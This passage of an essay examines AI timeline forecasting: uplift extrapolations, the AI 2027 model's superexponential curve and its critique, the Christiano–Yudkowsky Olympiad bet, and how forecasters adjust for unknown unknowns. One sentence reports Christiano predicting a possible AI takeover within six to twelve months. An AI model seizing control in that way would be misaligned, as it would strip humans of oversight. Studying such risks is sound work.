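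Anyone who accepts the equation but thinks AC is more than three and a half years away has to believe either that AI barely helps programmers at present, or that uplift minus one takes about ten months to double, twice as long as Kokotajlo thought. Both claims are much easier to test against evidence than the claim that AC is a long way off.

A reader can also run the equation backwards to check whether Kokotajlo's numbers are consistent. They imply an uplift of about 1.2x in September 2025, close to what Anthropic's staff reported around then. For April 2026 they imply about 1.6x, but the staff reported 4x. Some of the gap is explained by Mythos Preview being ahead of trend. The two surveys also differed somewhat, since the earlier one covered only heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. To account for the rest, Kokotajlo seems committed to thinking that the staff exaggerated more in April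 than in September. He may well have been right, but this is a definite claim that readers wouldn't have known to question if he had only said that uplift was "growing fast".

### The assumption nobody typed in

The model's largest assumption is that the doubling time, D, stays constant all the way to AC, and a reader who only changes the three inputs won't notice it. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, starting at five months, the wait from 2x would shrink from 21 months to 18. If each took 10% longer, the wait would grow to 25 months. These changes are small because only about four doublings remain. Starting from 1.04x, with nearly nine doublings remaining, the same two changes give 30 months and 67 months instead of 44. The assumption therefore matters much more to a reader who puts present uplift well below Kokotajlo's estimate.

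The forecasters knew that the assumption was only approximate. In their full model, growth is close to exponential while AC is far away and speeds up as AI learns to do the last few kinds of coding task. Kokotajlo's published median for AC was November 2027, half a year earlier than the date the simple model gives when run with his own medians. The median of Brendan Halstead, a colleague on the project, was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. A single run of the equation also leaves out the forecasters' uncertainty, which in Lifland's case put the 90th percentile in 2070.

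In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated uplift again, this time using self-reported uplift across all research work, and got mid-2028 for SAR, a harder milestone than AC. They gave reasons why an exponential might be too slow, and added that the self-reports might be too optimistic.

### A curve that reached infinity

In the model that accompanied *AI 2027*, the choice of curve mattered far more. The forecasters predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive by extrapolating the time horizon for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, which was about 15 minutes in April 2025. They gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth, with the horizon doubling every 4.5 months, and roughly 40% to superexponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

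A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal read the code and objected to this curve in particular. Such a curve reaches infinity after a finite time, and titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, gave the rule for when. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then

months until the horizon is infinite = T/α

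With T = 4.5 and α = 0.1, this is 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029. The formula includes neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs.

The effect is easiest to see by working out some waits. The two main forecasters disagreed about the horizon required: Lifland said ten years of human work and the other said a month and a half. If a month of work is 167 hours, the curves give these results, before the model adds anything for AI's own help with research:

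| Horizon at the start | Horizon required | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

The forecasters' requirements differed by a factor of 80, which amounts to a disagreement of more than two years on the exponential curve but less than eight months on the superexponential one. In the last row, AI starts out sixty billion times worse, and the exponential curve takes 17 years to reach the goal, while the superexponential one takes less than four.

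A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation. The median date moved back to 2035, because the exponential runs responded as they should, but the most likely date stayed in the middle of 2026. The peak of the distribution depended very little on how capable AI was in 2025, which was awkward for a project that had named its scenario after the most likely year.

Lifland at first defended the result, pointing out that the medians did move and saying that similar peaks seemed reasonable because growth in computing power would probably slow around 2029. Lifland later agreed that the model worked badly when the starting horizon was very low, and suggested this was because the team had in effect chosen the superexponential setting with the present horizon in mind. If AI had been far less capable, they would have given such a curve a much lower probability. This is a fair defence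 of the forecast for 2025, but it also means that people who used the model to see how the forecast would change with different evidence could get badly wrong answers.

### What the data could and couldn't decide

titotal also asked what justified this particular curve. One of the team's arguments was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. This does agree with the 10% figure, because each of these jumps is roughly six doublings and 0.9⁶ is a little over a half. But titotal doubted the premise. An amateur can do a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year's job needs experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

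The historical data did little to narrow the forecast. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. The curves matched the data about equally well, but for 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months. titotal then added plausible stories about which points to ignore and drew six curves in all. Their predictions for when superhuman coders would arrive ranged from within a year to never.

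Another problem appeared when titotal ran the model backwards. The team had written an equation for how AI's speed-up of research would grow between 2025 and the arrival of the superhuman coder. Extended back to 2022, the equation implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. But one of the forecasters had written elsewhere that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The equation would match that estimate only if the speed-up at the superhuman coder stage were just 1.17x. Nobody could have found this contradiction if the team had written only that AI was "starting to accelerate research".

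*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal sometimes went too far in demanding that every curve closely match past data. That seems right for the parts of the model that deal with things that had barely begun in 2025, since a forecaster who included only well-measured effects would have had to leave out the feedback loop. But it doesn't answer the complaint about the backward run, which compared the model with the forecasters' own beliefs rather than with data.

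### What the authors gave up, and what they kept

Lifland replied on behalf of Kokotajlo as well. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and conceded several of them:

- A graph they had shared publicly as a picture of the forecast didn't come from the model and didn't resemble its typical runs.
- One of their arguments for superexponential growth, about the shrinking delay between training an AI and releasing it, was no good. titotal had shown that it pointed the other way if it pointed anywhere.
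- They should have made it clear that the "exponential" runs also grew faster than exponentially once AI's help with research was included.
- They should have said that they had adjusted one input by judgment, when readers would naturally have assumed that it came from a fitted curve.

They defended the exercise, arguing that a forecaster has to estimate important factors even when there is no data on them. They considered their model the "least bad" available and challenged others to do better. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and superexponential growth was plausible. Lifland at first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, but later edited this to say that it plausibly would.

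By the time titotal published, Lifland had already released a revised model. It treated the 10% figure as uncertain instead of fixed, and its median date for the superhuman coder was 2029 or 2030, depending on the method. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 was still 25% to 40%. About 90% of runs now became superexponential eventually, more than before, but many did so only after the time horizon had grown. titotal couldn't see why the change should come late. Lifland's reason was that the argument for superexponential growth is stronger for long tasks, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks sounds much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

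Publishing the code let people who rejected this argument remove it from the model and see what forecast remained. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes an earlier decision to set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. According to Lifland, the revised model without any built-in superexponential growth still gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. So the disputed step accounted for perhaps half or more of the probability, but not all of it.

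The three-parameter model came out of the same dispute. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon AC required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend was, which led to vastly different predictions. titotal had asked for better evidence for the curve. The group instead gave most weight to uplift, for which the shape of the curve matters less, and kept time horizons as one method among three.

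### Looking for something to bet on

Forecasters can also test their numbers against each other's. By 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky had been arguing about takeoff for years. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump with little warning. They tried to find a question that would be settled soon and on which they would give different odds.

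Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly hard to agree on a bet. Yudkowsky suggested some developments that sounded more likely in Christiano's future than in his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, and the world economy doubling over some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much. He also didn't expect a $10 trillion training run until after humanity had confronted the danger from AI. He was willing to bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, in which case the winnings would be of little use to him.

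Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed about so much of the period before takeoff that it was hard to find predictions on which they clearly differed. Yudkowsky also spread his probability widely over near-term events. He thought it would be very difficult to find anything that he gave a 75% chance of happening within five years and Christiano gave 25%, because he rarely felt that sure about anything that wasn't obvious.

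Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up betting on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which sets six hard problems each year for the world's best school students. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, under the usual time limits and with a system built before the contest. He gave a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that the technical capability for gold would exist by the end of 2025. He had spent less time on the question and didn't revise his figure, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

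In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

| Outcome | Christiano's credence | Yudkowsky's credence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 2 in favour of Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 in favour of Christiano |

An observer who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now give 2 to 1 odds (67%) that Yudkowsky is the better guide. If no AI had won gold, the observer's probability that Christiano is the better guide should have risen only to 52%. Christiano expressed this in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano an eighth of a bit if none did.

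Yudkowsky gets no more credit than this because he also expected to lose. He put the chance of no gold at 84%, so the medal surprised both men, though it surprised him only somewhat less. If he had said 64%, the ratio would have been 8. Readers who remember only that he "won" will give him too much credit.

Bets like this also take a long time to settle an argument. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky's likely small loss and unlikely large gain would average out to a gain of about a twentieth of a bit. He would need about twenty such bets, on unrelated questions, to expect to be one bit ahead. Christiano noted that a bigger portfolio would have been better, but they had found only one question.

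### How little the medal says about takeoff

The medal can shift the odds on which forecaster to trust about the Olympiad by at most a factor of two. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, because either man could have been wrong about school mathematics and right about everything else. Christiano called the bet mainly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was no trend to extrapolate. Companies had invested little in getting AI to prove theorems, so a sudden success there wouldn't contradict his belief that progress is smooth in crowded, well-funded fields.

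One reader thought that even a factor of two was far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested about 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed. He moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote and added that it would be reasonable to hardly update.

But Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his credence in a "hard" takeoff from 30% to 50%. In odds, that is from 3:7 to 1:1, which implies a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3. Together with his 8% for gold overall, it means that he gave gold a probability of about 13% if a hard takeoff was coming and about 6% if it wasn't. Because he wrote down both credences in a hard takeoff, a reader can see that the change is hard to reconcile with his remark that the bet had little bearing on "deep facts about intelligence". Perhaps he thought that a surprise anywhere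 in AI should make him less sure of smooth progress, and he did write that losing would suggest his error bars were too narrow.

The choice of problems weakens the evidence further. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With a different set of problems, the same models could have won no medal or a far more impressive one. Christiano had partly anticipated this, saying he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problems.

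By November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress, with an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz lists this prediction among the reactions to METR's estimate of the speed of progress at Anthropic. That estimate is much more relevant to takeoff than any mathematics contest.

### Reasons for not giving a number

Yudkowsky gave odds on the Olympiad but refused to give any for the arrival of AGI. Weeks after his exchange with Christiano, he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). He had avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared the probabilities would be "stupider" than the intuitions if he relied on them. He also worried that thinking about timelines was bad for people's mental health, and that others might be more vulnerable than he was.

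An experienced person's judgment can draw on more knowledge than they could list, so a forecasting model may leave some of it out. Someone who writes down 2040 as their forecast may also start to defend it and stop noticing vaguer doubts that would have led them to a different year.

But refusing to state a number doesn't remove the need for one, because people still act on a view about timelines when they choose between a six-year degree and a two-year project. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his own behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. Forecasters also need a record of what they thought in order to notice that they have changed their mind or that events have gone against them. Yudkowsky hadn't thought for long about his 16% in the Olympiad bet, but people can give him credit for it now because he stated it. His objection is better read as a warning against letting a stated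 probability replace the intuition behind it. Forecasters who publish an all-things-considered view beside their model's output are trying to avoid that mistake.

A milder objection is that forecasters should give ranges instead of single numbers. One reader of the *AI 2027* model argued that our intuitions are only as good as the feedback that trained them, and that nobody has had much feedback about superintelligence. On this view, a forecaster who wavers between 40 and 50 for some median, and can't say why either is better, should report the whole range. Lifland agreed that nobody can estimate the parameters precisely but still thought the models were worth publishing because they give people new ways to think about the question.

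Ranges of this kind can leave a practical decision unsettled. Suppose a forecaster's credence in a fast takeoff is "somewhere from 20% to 50%", and a precaution is worth taking only if the probability is above 35%. The range doesn't settle whether to take the precaution, but whatever the forecaster does, they will have acted as if the probability were on one side of 35%. The forecaster also has to choose 20% and 50% somehow, and may be no surer of those than of a single number. A range does, however, make it clear that the choice of a number within it is arbitrary.

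### Too many stages

Another charge is that people who split a forecast into many steps and multiply the probabilities will get an answer that is too low, which is sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy. A sceptic might list six things that must all go right for takeoff to last less than a year, such as enough chips, enough data and AI with good research judgment, and generously give each a 70% chance. The product is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

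The multiplication is correct only if each 70% is the chance of that step *given that all the earlier ones have succeeded*, and people tend to forget this. If the first few obstacles to a fast takeoff have all fallen, AI is probably very good at overcoming obstacles. If the first step has a 70% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the answer is 0.7 × 0.9⁵, or 41%. The sceptic may also have listed unnecessary steps, which lower the product even though failing at them wouldn't prevent a fast takeoff.

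Adding up the lengths of stages can cause the opposite error. The more complicated of the two *AI 2027* models had a time-horizon stage, followed by six gaps to cross before reaching a superhuman coder. Using the forecasters' central estimates, titotal put the first stage at roughly 18 months and the six gaps at 24.5 months, or about three and a half years in all. But the distribution of each stage's length was skewed, so the true median is later, as titotal noted. The median wait for ASI can likewise be longer than the median wait for AC plus the median takeoff. The simulation avoids this error because it adds up the stages within each run.

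So splitting a forecast into stages can make an event look too unlikely if the forecaster multiplies probabilities, or too close if the forecaster adds times. In both cases, the forecaster should also estimate the whole directly and investigate if the two answers disagree. If a sceptic gets 12% from six stages but would refuse a bet at 30%, at least one of the stages is wrong, and having written them down lets the sceptic look for the error and correct it.

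### Borrowed authority

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they had tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible" because claims about the future are so often vague. They published their scenario with five research supplements and the code for its simulations. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, but few of them can have read the code. titotal worried most that casual readers would see the graphs and assume that the forecast rested on solid data or a deep understanding of AI progress. titotal did not object to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but knew of people who were basing life decisions on this one.

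Figures can mislead without anyone intending it, as they did in one part of the model. The supplement described fitting a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, to predict when AI would match the best human. In the simulation, however, each forecaster chose this date by judgment. The curve put it between early 2026 and early 2027, with 80% confidence, while Lifland's input ranged from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said that the curve had "informed" the choice. It's fine to overrule a curve, and titotal's own fit suggested that AI had already nearly reached its highest possible score, which titotal didn't believe either. But a reader of the supplement would have thought that the curve determined the date used in the simulation, when the forecasters' judgment did.

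Another reader explained that how much a forecast should persuade people depends on where the model's inputs come from. If well-informed people with a good record feel that superhuman coders could arrive by 2027, that is some evidence, but it is a different kind from a simple trend that points to 2027 regardless of what anyone feels. A model whose inputs come from intuition mostly provides the first kind of evidence but looks like it provides the second, so people who already share the forecasters' intuitions may count them twice.

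Lifland accepted part of this. The website's front page described the scenario as a "best guess", but the timelines supplement didn't say prominently that many of its inputs were judgment calls. Lifland had assumed that this would be obvious to anyone reading a forecast of AGI. Lifland could still add a disclaimer but was reluctant to, because people unused to such forecasts might conclude that the work was useless. Lifland admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. The supplement had at least shown forecasts by three people or groups side by side, with medians of 2027, 2028 and 2032, and readers should have been able to see from the spread that the inputs mattered.

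Critics of the model suggested putting the assumptions that decide the result at the front, next to a table showing how the result changes with them, which is more practical than a disclaimer. Such a table would have shown the problem with the superexponential curve before publication. It would also have helped readers who can't follow code but can see that making AI sixty billion times worse should push the predicted date back by more than 15 months.

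A table like this still wouldn't show whether the forecasters chose their inputs to get the answer they already believed. The agreement between the group's three methods in August 2026 encouraged Kokotajlo, who said he had guessed the parameters without calculating what they would imply. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds in a footnote that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Lifland, however, had seen the simple uplift model's results before settling on its parameters.

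## How should unknown unknowns change a forecast?

Varying a model's inputs doesn't show the effect of factors its builders left out. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures Project's model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and published 60% and 80% instead. Part of the reason was "other unknown unknowns", meaning factors Halstead hadn't thought of that would change the forecast.

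Forecasters can't directly estimate the effect of an unknown unknown, but they can estimate how likely a model is to have a serious flaw and consider what they would believe if it did.

### The chance that the model is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the arithmetic. (This is the same Toby Ord who later argued against naming a single year for TED-AI.) They were writing about particle colliders. Some people feared that a new collider might destroy the Earth, and an influential analysis of one such danger had put the chance below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues pointed out that this is only the chance of disaster if the analysis is right. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

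P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the analysis's own answer, the probability of X if its argument has no serious flaw. P(not A) is the chance that the argument does have one. P(X | not A) is a fallback, the probability that someone would give to X if they learned only that the argument had failed.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic, because the collider analysis took about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to 0.3%.

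Ord and colleagues divide flaws into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists didn't yet know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used Imperial units. More precise values for the quantities already in each model would not have prevented these mistakes.

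The fallback is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and the forecaster has to choose it. If Halstead's model failed, Halstead would still know how capable AI had become and what other people expected, but those expectations vary widely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites an aggregate of two forecasting sites that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030, and a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. A forecaster who falls back on the forecasting sites will adjust a model's output far less than one who falls back on the academics.

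### Taking ten points off

One way to reproduce Halstead's numbers is to give the model a 25% chance of being unsound, with a fallback of 30% for AC by 2030 and 50% by 2035:

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

This is only an illustration. Halstead published neither a weight nor a fallback, and other combinations fit equally well:

| Chance that the model is unsound | Fallback for AC by January 2030 | Fallback for AC by January 2035 |
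|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

Forecasters in different rows would all publish 60% and 80%, but they would revise those forecasts by very different amounts if someone found a fatal bug in the model. With a fallback of 0%, the forecast for 2030 would fall from 60% to 0%. With a fallback of 50%, it would fall by only ten points, because that forecaster never relied much on the model. If forecasters published their weights and fallbacks, readers would know how large a revision to expect.

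The chance of a flaw must be at least one in seven, or about 14%. If it were any smaller, even a fallback estimate of 0% wouldn't lower the forecast from 70% to 60%.

### Which way should the adjustment point?

The direction of the adjustment was easy to determine for colliders, because practically any fallback probability is higher than two in a billion. Ord and colleagues concede that this doesn't hold for ordinary probabilities. If a model gives 70%, the fallback could be higher or lower, and the forecast should move towards it.

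In April 2025 the AI 2027 model gave December 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, but Lifland published a median of 2030. Lifland later wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that this allowed for "the model being confused, a poor framework, missing factors". On their own, these worries don't explain why the date should move later, because a confused model could be wrong in either direction. Lifland also moved it later because alternative models and rules of thumb seemed, on the whole, to point to longer timelines. In terms of the formula, Lifland had a late fallback. By the same reasoning, a forecaster whose model gave 2060 when everything else pointed to 2040 should move the date earlier to allow for mistakes.

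In December 2025, Lifland wanted to make a smaller allowance for unknown limitations because the group had tested its new model much more thoroughly. Lifland's adjustment moved the median for AC from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. This delay of about a year and a half was much the same as before, and was smaller only as a proportion of the remaining wait, which it lengthened by roughly a third instead of roughly 40%. The adjustment also covered a possible shortage of training data, which Lifland had thought of but the model didn't include. The AI Futures Project reported that by April 2026 faster progress in coding had brought Lifland's adjusted median forward to mid-2030, earlier than the model's unadjusted median in December.

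One general reason to expect unknown factors to delay AC is that AC requires AI to handle every kind of coding work a company needs. A kind of work that the forecaster has overlooked may delay AC, but it can't bring AC forward. If the forecaster has overlooked two kinds, each with an independent 20% chance of causing a two-year delay, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

Unknown accelerators are probably rarer than unknown obstacles, but a single one could matter more. A better training method, for example, might speed up nearly every kind of work at once. So a forecaster may well have overlooked more obstacles than accelerators, but the overlooked factors won't necessarily cause a delay on balance.

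Past mistakes give some evidence about direction. Here are several that forecasters later found in their own or others' models:

| Flaw | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|
| The AI 2027 model ignored the growing difficulty of software research and overestimated how much early AI would speed it up, partly because of a bug | Superhuman coder about two years later |
| The AI 2027 model ignored the computing power that experiments need | About one year later |
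| The AI Futures model treated today's progress as though humans were achieving it without AI's help | AC later |
| The AI Futures model ignored the time needed to retrain AI | Takeoff somewhat slower |
| Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year | AGI sooner |

Four of the five corrections made the forecast later or slower, but those four all concern one group's models, and people who build two models are likely to repeat some mistakes in both. The error in Cotra's model was also very large. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes the writer Scott Alexander's finding that algorithms improved by 200% a year, compared with the 30% Cotra's model assumed. Over a decade, 30% annual growth makes algorithms about 14 times as efficient, while 200% makes them about 59,000 times as efficient. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly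 from one paper about a single task, which turned out to be a poor guide to the rest.

Lifland wrote in December 2025 that pushing the forecast for the superhuman coder back to 2030 had been the right instinct. The evidence was the group's new model, which predicted a date three to five years later than the old model had. If the new model was right, Lifland's change was in the right direction but too small.

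AI progress then came faster than the group had forecast, and the rule that things always take longer than you think has lately been a poor one for AI. According to Lifland and colleagues, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration implied by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If SAR arrives in 2027, as Lifland now expects, December 2028 was too late a date for the superhuman coder, and 2030 was even further off. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had also expected slower progress than occurred.

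### Later, or only less certain?

A forecaster who distrusts a model can shift its distribution, widen it, or do both. These can have opposite effects on the chance of early arrival. Suppose a model has a median wait of three years for AC, with a 10% chance that it takes less than one year and a 10% chance that it takes more than nine. One forecaster makes every wait a third longer. Another keeps the median at three years but moves the 10th and 90th percentiles out to about seven months and 15 years. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, the probabilities are:

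| | AC within 1 year | AC within 3 years | AC within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 10% | 50% | 92% |
| Every wait a third longer | 5% | 37% | 86% |
| Same median, wider distribution | 19% | 50% | 83% |

The two adjusted forecasts nearly agree about the next ten years, but the wider one gives almost four times the chance of AC within a year. Anyone preparing for early arrival needs to know which adjustment the forecaster made. Halstead's published cuts alone don't show this, because both original figures were above 50%, and such figures fall whether the forecaster shifts the distribution later or widens it. But Halstead also wrote that unknown unknowns should move the median later.

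Kokotajlo explicitly made both changes in December 2025. He moved his whole distribution a year later, which took his median for AC from 2029 to 2030. He then widened it in both directions, leaving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. Lifland also combined the two changes that month, but his median moved by only a year and a half, while his 90th percentile moved by 23 years, from 2062 to 2085.

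Widening a forecast's range is easier to justify than shifting its median. Someone who knows only that a model may be wrong has a reason to be less certain. To move the median as well, they need a reason to think the truth lies on one side of the model's answer.

### Unknowns that change the length of takeoff

Forecasters can't simply reuse their allowance for a late AC when they estimate the length of takeoff, because the AI Futures model omits different factors there. It leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy, and the possibility that companies with vast numbers of AI researchers will switch to research that needs less computing power. All of these would shorten takeoff.

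In December 2025, Lifland thought that accounting for the model's unknown limitations and mistakes would, on average, make its predicted takeoff slower, but that accounting for its known omissions, such as new chips and factories, would speed it up by more. Lifland therefore raised the chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year from the model's 26% to 30%, and in under three years from 43% to 60%. The three-year chance rose more because chips and factories take time to build, so they have less effect on a takeoff that ends within months.

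Halstead dealt with the two kinds of omission separately in August 2026, using rules applied to each simulated takeoff from AC to TED-AI. To allow for the missing hardware automation, Halstead gave each run a maximum length, drawn with equal chance from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. To allow for "unknown serial bottlenecks", steps that companies must complete one after another, Halstead gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. (Unlike the 25% weight in the earlier illustration, this figure is Halstead's own.)

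Here is what the two rules do to an invented model output:

| Time from AC to TED-AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 20% | 15% |
| 6 months to 2 years | 28% | 46% |
| Over 2 and up to 5 years | 16% | 21% |
| Over 5 and up to 10 years | 16% | 13% |
| Over 10 years | 20% | 5% |

The minimum cuts the probability of a very short takeoff by a quarter. The maximum halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years, to 18% in the example, and cuts the probability of one longer than ten years by three quarters. Halstead believed that including hardware automation would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely", so halving their probability looks like a cautious version of that belief.

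Both rules push probability towards the middle, so the adjusted distribution is *narrower* than the original, even though the adjustment is partly an allowance for ignorance. The long takeoffs were in the simulations only because the model lacked a factor that Halstead could name, so removing them corrects a known mistake. Only the minimum allows for unknown factors, and it makes sense that it mainly affects short takeoffs, since an unforeseen four-month step would turn a two-month takeoff into a six-month one but lengthen a five-year takeoff by only about 7%.

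The crude rules create peaks in probability at exactly six months, two years, five years and ten years, and these peaks have no meaning. Halstead also reweighted the runs to match the later forecast for AC. Runs with an early AC tend to have fast takeoffs in this model, so giving them less weight makes the forecast takeoff somewhat slower. Doubts about when AC will arrive therefore affect Halstead's forecast of how long takeoff will last, even though these are separate questions.

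### The missing training runs

Halstead had reason to expect unseen bottlenecks because the group had only just added one, retraining time, to its model. A company that discovers a better way to train AI has to train a new system before the discovery gives it smarter researchers.

A fixed delay per doubling matters most in a very fast takeoff. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first takes three months, ten doublings take 9.7 months, and an infinite number would take ten months. If each doubling also requires a month of retraining, ten take nearly 20 months, and the total no longer approaches a limit. If every doubling took 12 months instead, an extra month per doubling would lengthen the takeoff by only about 8%.

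The example exaggerates the effect, because a company could save up several discoveries for one training run, or use shorter runs. When the AI Futures Project added training runs to its model, takeoff became only "somewhat slower". Even so, all of the group's earlier takeoff forecasts had overestimated the chance of very fast takeoffs, at least in the model output.

The group began simulating training runs because of its research for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy scenario, and the change also let it estimate the effects of restricting computing power. The group had found a flaw in its takeoff forecast while working on an unrelated question. This is a reason to use a forecasting model for several purposes, since each may require details that its builders could ignore for the others.

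The allowance for unknown factors need not shrink after such a discovery. There is one fewer unknown, but forecasters have also learned that their model can lack something this basic for months without anyone noticing. Halstead kept an allowance for bottlenecks after the group had corrected this omission, because there might be "similar things we haven't thought of yet". That is reasonable as long as the allowance covers only further omissions. If Halstead had chosen the six-month minimum by thinking about retraining, the forecast would count the same delay twice.

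### What disagreement adds

A factor that one forecaster has never considered may be familiar to another. This makes other people's forecasts a natural fallback and lends some support to Ord's argument that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution.

Ord argues that very smart, well-informed people disagree too much about timelines for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. To be that confident, you would have to think it very unlikely that the people who disagree with you see things more clearly than you do. If they are your equals, they see more clearly about half the time. They also come from different fields and bring evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is in a good position to judge. Many of the experts have broad distributions themselves, including Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early.

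Ord's own distribution, with its median of 2038, gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. He suggests that people could do much worse than to average the distributions of three experts who disagree. For an average with equal weights,

variance of the average distribution = mean of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose one expert expects a wait of three years, with a standard deviation of one, and another expects 20 years, with a standard deviation of two. The average of their distributions has a mean of 11.5 years and a variance of 2.5 + 72.25, which gives a standard deviation of about 8.6 years. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from their disagreement. The distribution has two separate peaks, and both experts would be very surprised if AI arrived in about 11.5 years. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't justify a smooth,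 broad curve. Ord's curve is smooth and broad because the real experts' distributions are wide enough to overlap.

The argument is weaker if the experts aren't equals. Todd's scores suggest that some groups have lately been better at forecasting AI than others, which would be a reason to give those groups more weight. Experts who have copied each other's views also add less information than the same number of independent experts would. Even a wide averaged forecast can be too narrow, and experts who agree can still be wrong, if everyone has overlooked the same thing. For months, Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about takeoff while both used a model that left out retraining time.

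A book might take five years to have any influence, but Ord's distribution implies only a one-in-five chance that it will come too late, so he concludes that it keeps 80% of its value. He thinks people working on AI risk may be neglecting such slow projects.

Greenblatt replied that most people should focus on early arrival even if they accept a broad distribution, because work aimed at early arrival is more neglected and it's easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. Greenblatt also thought that early arrival was more dangerous, and that preparations for it would mostly remain useful if AI came later, while preparations for late arrival would help less if AI came early. Greenblatt considered early arrival more likely than Ord did, giving a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years.

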